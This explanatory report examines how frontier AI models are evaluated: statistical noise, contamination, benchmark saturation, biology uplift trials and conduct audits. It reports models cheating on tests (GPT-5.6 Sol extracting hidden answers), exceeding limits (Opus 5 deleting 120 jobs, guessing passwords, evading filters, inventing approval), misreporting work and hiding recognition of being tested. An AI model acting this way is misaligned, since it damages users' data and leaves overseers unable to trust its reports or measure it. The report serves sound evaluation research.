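For one test in the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic selected 45 software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour, and set the threshold at half of them, or 22.5. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, or 47.2%. The standard error is √(0.472 × 0.528 / 45), about 7.4 percentage points, or 3.3 problems, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 33% to 62%. Anthropic recorded the result as below the threshold, which is true of those 45 problems. But the model missed the threshold by less than half a standard error, so we can't tell from this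 test whether it would solve more or less than half of all problems of this kind. Repeating the test reduces the noise from chance variation between attempts, but not the uncertainty from having only 45 problems.

Larger tests are more precise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, models try to find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others have already published. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them in November 2026, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. Each figure has a standard error of less than one percentage point, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

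However, a precise score on one test may not represent a model's ability across a whole field. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), Anthropic added in a footnote that Mythos 5.2 was roughly level with Opus 5.5 on its other cyber evaluations. A reader who saw only the headline result would think the new model had a clear lead in cybersecurity generally.

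The number of attempts can change a result even more than the number of tasks. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is:

*P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A model that usually fails a task can therefore still count as having solved it under pass@30. This calculation applies to each task separately. A model that always solved one task in ten and never solved the others would also have an average success rate of 10%, but its pass@30 score would still be 10%.

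The relevant figure depends on what the user is trying to do. Someone who can work in private and see immediately whether an attempt has succeeded can keep trying, so pass@30 is a reasonable guide. If the first failure would alert the victim, pass@1 is more relevant. Anthropic similarly says of its network challenges that success within many attempts may not directly help a novice who needs the model to do everything alone.

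### What a failed test can show

A genuine success proves that a model has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test. But a model can have the ability and still fail because the prompt was unclear, a tool broke, time ran out, or it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Some of these problems turned up when Anthropic had Claude review the autonomy tests for Opus 4.6. The review found gaps in the test infrastructure that could have affected scores, including grading failures and problems with submission formats. It also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes kept revising a working solution until it introduced a bug. Anthropic thought the results were sound overall, partly because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best score.

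Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the infrastructure for evaluating the model. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the measurements. It did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. But it expects teams to rely more on models as the models improve.

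Suppose that nothing goes wrong and a model simply fails every time. The result still leaves room for a substantial ability. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 5.8%. A model with that success rate would still have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 further attempts. Failing all 50 attempts is therefore weak evidence that an attacker who can try many times would fail.

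Showing that a model rarely misbehaves takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that handles a million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If a developer produces 30,000 prompts by rewording 100 scenarios, the test may provide little more information than 100 trials would.

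Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Developers can partly address this by using rule-out tests, which are deliberately easier than the dangerous task. The reasoning is that any model with the dangerous ability could also do the easier task, so a model that fails the easier task lacks that ability. Anthropic justified its suite of small research projects this way, since a model that could not do most of them would not perform as well as an entry-level researcher.

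Failing an easier task rules out a dangerous ability only if the dangerous task requires the easier one and the testers elicited the model's abilities well enough to trust the failure. A model that passes may or may not have the dangerous ability, because real research involves much more than a set of short projects. A rule-out test is therefore most useful while models still fail it.

### When a success is not genuine

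A model can score well on a test without having the ability being tested if the answers were in its training data and it remembers them, a problem called contamination. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 edition of a well-known American mathematics competition, and Anthropic says that contamination may have inflated the score. The company filters its training data to reduce the problem but says that this "is not an exact science". A test based on published material, such as CVE Rediscovery, carries the same risk unless the developer limits it to items that appeared after the model's training data ended.

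A model with access to the web can also find the answers during the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Anthropic blocked web pages whose addresses matched any of 27 patterns. It later improved its detection of cheating, found three more cases and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

The better detector also led Anthropic to correct the scores on BrowseComp, a test in which models search for facts that are hard to find online. In March 2026, a month after the card came out, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in the best run by a single agent. It marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a run by several agents working together, it found 11 and reran those questions with the leaked answers blocked. The model still solved eight, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

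These corrections are small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but the two methods can give different scores. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong in the second case, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points rather than 0.24. Marking an answer wrong assumes that the model could not have solved the question without the shortcut, and the second run showed that it usually could.

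With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice changed the result by more than a factor of 20. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is not the time for which a model can run without stopping. It is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. Researchers can estimate it by fitting a curve such as:

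*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. At *t* = *h*, the probability of success is one half.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent harness. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

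| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each treatment is open to objection. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success treats skill at exploiting a test as skill at the task. Discarding the attempts removes data unevenly, because cheating was more common on some tasks than others, and it left METR with no data for several informative long ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 once they put on boots.

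The estimates are so far apart partly because the test contains few long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. If a model appears to succeed at most of the long tasks, there is little data on where its performance falls off, and changing a few grades can move the estimate a long way. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared.

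METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A developer could therefore lower the cheating rate by improving its instructions, without changing the model. Readers of a score need to know how the testers looked for cheating, how much they found and how they graded it.

### Saturation and the search for harder tests

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them or show the limits of their ability. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that the model had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations. The model scored about 100% on Cybench in 30 attempts and 66% in a single attempt at CyberGym, a test based on known flaws in real software. Anthropic said it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression".

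Cybench supports this conclusion better than CyberGym does. Opus 4.6 scored 66% on CyberGym, so that benchmark could presumably still have distinguished it from a stronger model. Anthropic gives results for 49 challenges from a wider set that included Cybench, and Opus 4.6 solved 45 of them. Anthropic also had evidence from its internal work, where it saw abilities that the benchmarks did not capture, including some it had expected to appear only later.

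Opus 4.6 also scored above the threshold on most of the automated tests of AI research. In one, it made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, against a threshold of four times. It failed some tests, including one that required it to write a compiler for an unfamiliar language. A compiler translates code into a form a computer can run, and the model's passed 65.83% of the complex checks, against a threshold of 90%. Anthropic still concluded that the tests in that suite were no longer useful for ruling out that a model had reached the research threshold, and said it would discontinue them. It based its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

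Saturation can hide large differences between models. If one model solves 39 of 40 challenges and another solves all 40, the scores cannot show whether the second is slightly better or could also solve problems ten times as hard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that this had happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, so they could look similar. Newer tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

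Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. harshitrathod (2026) reports that it solved every Cybench challenge in a single attempt. Anthropic later explained that no public exploit benchmark had been difficult enough to measure the model, so it had instead asked the model to find previously unknown flaws in real software and develop exploits for them. These tests showed what the model could do but gave no score that Anthropic could compare precisely with those of later models.

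Academic researchers then produced two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic worked with them. *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Anthropic's results from jixiaxue 知识库, gives the initial scores. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of success on 21 of 41 known flaws, while the next-best model did so on two. On ExploitGym, it succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks through the intended flaw within a two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Including successes through other flaws raises the totals to 226 and 36. Both tests left plenty of room for higher scores and clearly separated models that had scored similarly on older tests.

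By July, Anthropic was reporting five cyber tests for Opus 5, including ExploitBench and two that were new to its cards, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its card. In a November review of the Mythos 5.2 card, thezvi called ExploitBench "essentially saturated".

ExploitBench therefore lasted about six months. Cybench, published in 2024, lasted until February 2026. Two tests are too few to establish a trend, and "essentially saturated" is one reviewer's description. Even so, a test that becomes obsolete in six months may cover only two or three generations of models, and researchers need time to build and check its replacement.

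The other two tests have remained useful for longer. thezvi reports that Mythos 5.2 made substantial progress on CyScenarioBench without saturating it, and that it solved 341 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym. That is a success rate of 39%, up from 17% or 25%, depending on which earlier count is comparable. The comparison is rough because the number of tasks has also changed. Some of the unsolved tasks are impossible, so the highest achievable score is below 100% and ExploitGym may be closer to saturation than 39% suggests.

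Longer tests are also getting closer to saturation. In its contribution to the Mythos 5.2 card, which thezvi quotes, METR relayed two results that Anthropic had reported from internal tests. The model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. It also nearly saturated an internal long-horizon task of which earlier models had solved between half and three quarters. Developers can keep making tests longer, but longer tasks cost more to build, run and grade. Developers will usually be able to afford fewer of them, which increases the statistical uncertainty of the results.

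## Trials with people and assessments by experts

Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, scored about 43% on a set of virology questions that combine text and images. Human experts averaged 22% on the same test, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The test measures how well a model answers questions that specialists wrote. But CB-1 is about people with basic training, who may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer, and who still have to do the physical work themselves. Developers therefore also test people working with a model.

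### How an uplift trial works

The organisers of an uplift trial recruit people with the background they are worried about and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. One group can use the model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Graders then score the work, ideally without knowing which group it came from. The result is usually a ratio:

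*uplift = average result with the model / average result without it*

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Organisers can also pre-register the trial by recording, before they see any results, which outcome they will judge it by and how large an effect would matter. This stops them from choosing whichever measure looks best afterwards.

Expert red teaming is quicker and less structured than a controlled trial. For Opus 4.5, one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model over two days and wrote a report, with no fixed threshold for the result. The specialist found that the model made fewer critical errors than earlier models and, unlike them, produced some ideas for enhanced threats that seemed credible. Anthropic called this a preliminary warning sign. Because there was no control group, the assessment can't show how much of the result came from the model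 rather than the expert.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

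Staff gave participants safety training but no technical instruction. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so that the graders could not tell which group a sample came from.

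Four of the 77 people in the model group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). One more completion in the model group would have made the rates almost identical, and two more would have put that group ahead. The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the control group's or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

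The researchers had expected many more people to finish, about 14 (18.8%) without models and 31 (40.4%) with them. Because only five people in the control group finished, the model group would have needed 13 completions (17%) to pass the usual one-sided 5% test of significance. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The trial would therefore probably have missed a near doubling in the number of novices who finished.

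Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been if more people had finished.

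Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the model group did so about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Several findings may explain why models that beat experts on written questions helped novices so little. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, errors that novices would have struggled to notice. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image to a model. People with more practice using the models might have benefited more, although heavier users did no better at cell culture.

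The conditions were easier than those of a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they worked alone, could not study the subject at home and had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

### A written trial with experts

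Anthropic also runs faster trials in which participants write a plan but do no laboratory work. For Opus 4.5, the consultancy Deloitte designed a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise tried to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic used the results to assess whether the model had reached CBRN-4, an earlier threshold that concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

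The company set two thresholds in advance, and reaching either would have been an important sign of rising capability. One was an average score more than twice the control group's. The other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. A single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. The table gives results for three models, with control scores calculated from the published ratios.

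| Model | Score with the model | Control group's score | Uplift | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32× | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82× | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97× | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first threshold. A score of about 0.678 instead of 0.668 would have reached it, as would a control score of 0.334 instead of 0.339. Differences this small could easily come from which people happened to be in each group.

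The ratio also depends on the design of the trial. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, and Anthropic attributes the control group's higher score in the Opus 4.5 trial to the extra time. More time can lower the ratio even if the model is just as helpful, because people working without the model have more room to improve. If the control group scored 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1, the ratio could not exceed 2.

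Anthropic described its thresholds as highly conservative because even a protocol with one critical failure would probably not work. It also warned that skill at writing protocols may correlate poorly with success in practice. It concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed CBRN-4, but said the case was less clear than it would like, partly because it had limited knowledge of how state programmes work.

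The next large step came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's card, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. If the scale was the same, 4.3 is below the threshold that Anthropic had called an important signal five months earlier. But nobody produced a complete protocol, which supports Anthropic's view that the threshold was conservative. The figures also show that these trials are noisy, since participants had more critical failures with Opus 4.6 than other participants had with the older Opus 4.5.

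### The evidence that models have not crossed CB-2

CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace scarce specialists, so helping someone follow a known procedure is not enough. The Mythos 5.2 card, quoted by thezvi, includes an exercise that comes closer to testing this. Sixteen people took part in each of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. These topics are presumably substitutes for weapons work that would be too dangerous to set as an exercise.

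Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In the other scenario, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the participants took the full 16 hours, or two working days, the estimated time without the model is about 7.5 times as long.

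These opinions about what would have happened without the model can be wrong. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without models became more confident over time that models would have helped them, while people with models became less confident that the models helped.

By contrast, the graders have given no report to date a feasibility score above 3 out of 10, and the best overall report in the exercise came from a team of bacteriophage experts. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The model cited only loosely relevant papers and treated small variations on existing work as more original than they were.

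This pattern is the main support for the finding that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2. A world-leading specialist can judge which approach will work, and a model that only speeds up the surrounding work doesn't replace that judgement. But a low feasibility score is evidence that the model can't replace such specialists only if a team that included them would have scored much higher in the same 16 hours. Teams also reported significant problems with the software they used, which may have held some of them back for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

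Anthropic's confidence has varied from model to model. In June, it wrote that its judgement on Mythos 5 was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2.

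An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed the CB-2 threshold but criticised the evidence as thin. It found that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that an automated test on designing RNA sequences understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the people in the comparison had two to ten times the model's resources.

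thezvi accepts the verdict on Mythos 5.2 too, but objects that Anthropic did not make clear what higher number would have changed it. Without such a number, a run of small improvements may never trigger the threshold. Anthropic recognised this danger in the Opus 4.5 card, and for that reason declined to treat a test of creative biology as strong evidence.

In Anthropic's defence, any single threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. The Opus 4.5 trial had one, and a result of 2.01 instead of 1.97 would not have meant a materially more dangerous model. Anthropic has also said which weaknesses it considers disqualifying, so a model without those weaknesses would at least undermine its stated reasons.

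But a developer can describe almost any model as having imperfect judgement, and a threshold score set in advance would have limited its freedom to do so. Anthropic could, for instance, have committed to treating any report that scored above 5 for feasibility as grounds for stronger safeguards. For now, the lack of a threshold weakens the method more than the conclusion, because the best score was 3, well below any threshold Anthropic would plausibly have chosen. Once teams start to score 5 or 6, the lack of a threshold could change the conclusion.

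### Sample size and timing

Many trials are far smaller than the one in Cambridge. Esvelt (2025) asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of a newly described biological threat before the report on it became public. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two had only web search. The Claude group scored 28 and the web search group scored 43, but the difference was not significant. With two people in the control group, one unusually good or bad answer could have changed the comparison completely. The model reasoned correctly when one of the report's authors prompted it, so the Claude group's low score partly reflected what the participants knew to ask.

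Making trials large enough is expensive. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates without and with the model. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, *z₁* is 1.645 and *z₂* is 0.842. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their participants already spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. A trial using an easier task that more people complete would need fewer participants, but the task would resemble the dangerous task less closely.

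Long trials also lag behind model releases. Participants in the Cambridge trial got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Anthropic's Opus 4.1 four days before, too late to use either for most of the work. The results appeared in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. A finding about mid-2025 models therefore offers little reassurance about later models.

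Written trials are shorter, but they still take longer than automated tests. Anthropic ran the human trials for Opus 4.5 on an earlier helpful-only snapshot and used automated tests to check that the snapshot performed as well as the released model. The evidence from the human trials therefore depended partly on the automated tests it was meant to supplement.

The same dependence affects Anthropic's policy of sometimes skipping uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. The company has to judge how far a model has advanced before it knows how much the model helps people, and a saturated benchmark can make a large advance look small. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 came out seven weeks apart, yet the graders' estimate of the work saved nearly doubled between them. Some of that increase may be noise, but Anthropic would not have seen it without the second exercise.

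## Tests of a model's conduct, and models that recognise tests

Capability tests and uplift trials show what people could do with a model's help, while conduct tests check what the model does of its own accord, such as whether it deletes files without permission or hides its mistakes from the user. This behaviour matters more as developers give models real tools and longer tasks, because a badly behaved model can then do damage even if its user means no harm.

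Anthropic assessed Opus 5's conduct with much the same mix of simulations, monitoring and readings of the model's internals as it later used for Mythos 5.1. Experts read hundreds of transcripts, and automated tools generated or screened far more.

### Simulated scenarios

Anthropic calls its main conduct test an automated behavioural audit. Each session starts from a short description of a situation, usually written by a person. An investigator model then simulates everyone and everything the tested model deals with, writing the standing instructions, playing the user and inventing tool results. The investigator can also rewind the conversation to try another approach. Afterwards, a judge model reads the transcript and scores the tested model on several dozen dimensions, such as whether it deceived the user or ignored an explicit constraint.

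For Opus 5, Anthropic used about 1,600 descriptions and ran each one twice. The investigators were versions of Opus 4.8 and Mythos, and Mythos 5 was the judge. In the main runs, the investigator could give Opus 5 real tools on an isolated computer, so the investigator did not have to invent every result.

Opus 5 had better overall scores than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and it cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison. But it ignored explicit limits about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. In one session, Opus 5 received a reminder to get fresh confirmation before deleting data. It quoted the reminder in its reasoning, but treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient confirmation and deleted 120 jobs.

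These scores are useful mainly for comparing models. The judge scores almost every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. The averages therefore depend on the mix of scenarios and can't be used to estimate how often a customer would encounter a given problem.

Anthropic also ran about 1,000 sessions with its product filters on. Opus 5 did slightly worse on some dimensions because Opus 4.8, a less well-aligned model, answered some of the requests that the filters blocked. Anthropic still considers the filtered product safer, because Opus 4.8 is less able to help a malicious user.

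Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, which set a record on the audit in September, is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits. The company had also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. But in a narrower test of Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

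The audit's biggest structural weakness is that Claude models serve as the investigator and the judge as well as the model under test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that models from one family may agree only because they share assumptions. It claims that Anthropic states some of its verdicts more confidently than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

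Anthropic has tried another kind of check, though it too relies on Claude. It gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it to compare them with a near-final draft of the Opus 5 alignment assessment. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but found two main shortfalls. Anthropic had not discussed how Opus 5 behaves when it manages other AI agents, whose claims it sometimes passes on without checking, and had understated how often Opus 5 makes confident claims and later retracts them. Anthropic revised the draft in response. This kind of review can catch omissions that an outside reader could not notice, but only if someone at the company has discussed the omitted problem.

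### Records of real use and training

Anthropic's staff use new models for their own work before release, and automated monitors check records of that use. The monitors caught Opus 5 trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic says the model did this to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. In one case, an intermediate version that had accidentally lost access to a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. The monitors found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

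The rate per completion can make misbehaviour look rarer than it would to a user, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one job. If each of 200 completions had an independent 0.01% chance of containing such an attempt, the job would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰). The attempts probably cluster in jobs where something blocks the model, so most jobs would carry a lower risk than that and the difficult ones a higher one.

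The rate also counts only the attempts the monitors caught. If they caught half of all attempts, the true rate would be twice as high. Developers can test the monitors to estimate what share they catch. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI described such tests in October 2026. It ran its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which advanced agents tried to evade or disable the monitors.

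Training produces even more material than internal use does. Anthropic's tools summarised about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and people checked the notable claims. The clearest problem was overconfidence. In one episode, the model guessed the answer to a puzzle about folding a cube, then gave an explanation that implied it had worked it out.

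Records of real work have an advantage over simulations because they contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. But ordinary work offers few opportunities for serious misconduct, so a clean record is only weak evidence of how the model would behave if such an opportunity arose.

### Readings of internal activity

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its decision, so researchers also examine the model's internal activity, which they call white-box analysis. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates this activity at each point in a text into a short description in ordinary language.

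Anthropic gives an example from an expense-auditing task. Opus 5 noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and point out the overlap. The readings at the same point included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

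In another case, the model used a workaround without asking after a policy blocked it from deleting database rows. The readings suggested that it believed the user had already approved, but the transcript contained no approval. A developer would respond differently to a model that invents permission than to one that knows it has none. Anthropic had found the second kind in Mythos 5 in June, when internal readings indicated that the model recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressions while taking them.

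Anthropic applied the method mostly to an early version of Opus 5 and to transcripts that its monitors had flagged. The findings therefore show what kinds of hidden reasoning occur, but not how common they are. The translations could also be wrong, because a trained network produces them and researchers cannot directly check them against the model's internal reasoning.

### How often models recognise a test

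Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, looking for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity, or directly asking the model to tell tests from real use. These methods can give very different results.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research. In AISI's main test, the model mentioned that it might be in a test 9.8% of the time. AISI also asked the model to tell transcripts of real use from synthetic imitations, shown in pairs. Anthropic quotes AISI as finding that Opus 5 chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7 and the 50% expected from guessing. A model may therefore be very good at recognising tests even if it seldom mentions them.

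There is good evidence that evaluation awareness can grow during training. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic also saw a steady increase while training Opus 4.5 by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results. A plausible explanation is that a model tends to earn more reward if it works out the grading criteria.

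Chinese models show the increase too. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

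Much of this awareness never appears in the text. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, breaks down the model's turns in audit conversations.

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None detected | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In internal readings only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Excluding unclear cases, the model showed awareness in 7.6% of turns but expressed it in only 1.1%, so someone reading only the text would have noticed about one case in seven.

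This makes it hard to interpret a fall in how often a model says it suspects a test. Opus 5 voiced suspicion less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 in Anthropic's audit, and Anthropic says it does not know why. The model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have left more of its suspicions out of its reasoning. The second possibility is serious because, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of Mythos and Opus 4.7. When training penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

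*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of audit transcripts in which a model treated the situation as a test and internal readings connected this to a specific choice it made. The share rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

### How recognition distorts a result

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *A* when it recognises a test and at rate *U* when it does not. If it recognises a proportion *a* of the tests, the rate that testers observe is:

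*T = a × A + (1 − a) × U*

Testers want to know *U* because it is closer to the rate in real use. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so *A* is zero and *U* = *T* / (1 − *a*). *U* is then about 1.75 times the observed rate if *a* is 43%, as the readings for Mythos 5.2 might suggest, and 20 times the observed rate if *a* is 95%.

A factor of 1.75 would not change many safety verdicts, but the true factor could be much larger, because the calculation assumes that the model recognises dangerous and harmless scenarios as tests equally often. Dangerous ones are probably easier to recognise, because staged opportunities for sabotage or blackmail are unusual. If only a tenth of the scenarios tempt the model to misbehave, and it recognises exactly those, then *a* is only 10%, yet the testers observe no misbehaviour, however badly the model would behave in real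 use.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In a study published in November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models heeded warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

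The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the researchers wanted them to heed warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test measured resistance to prompt injection, which gave them a reason to distrust the warning. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Models that guessed correctly may also have understood the situation better in other ways. Still, the 38.5-point gap suggests that a score can depend heavily on what the model thinks the tester is looking for.

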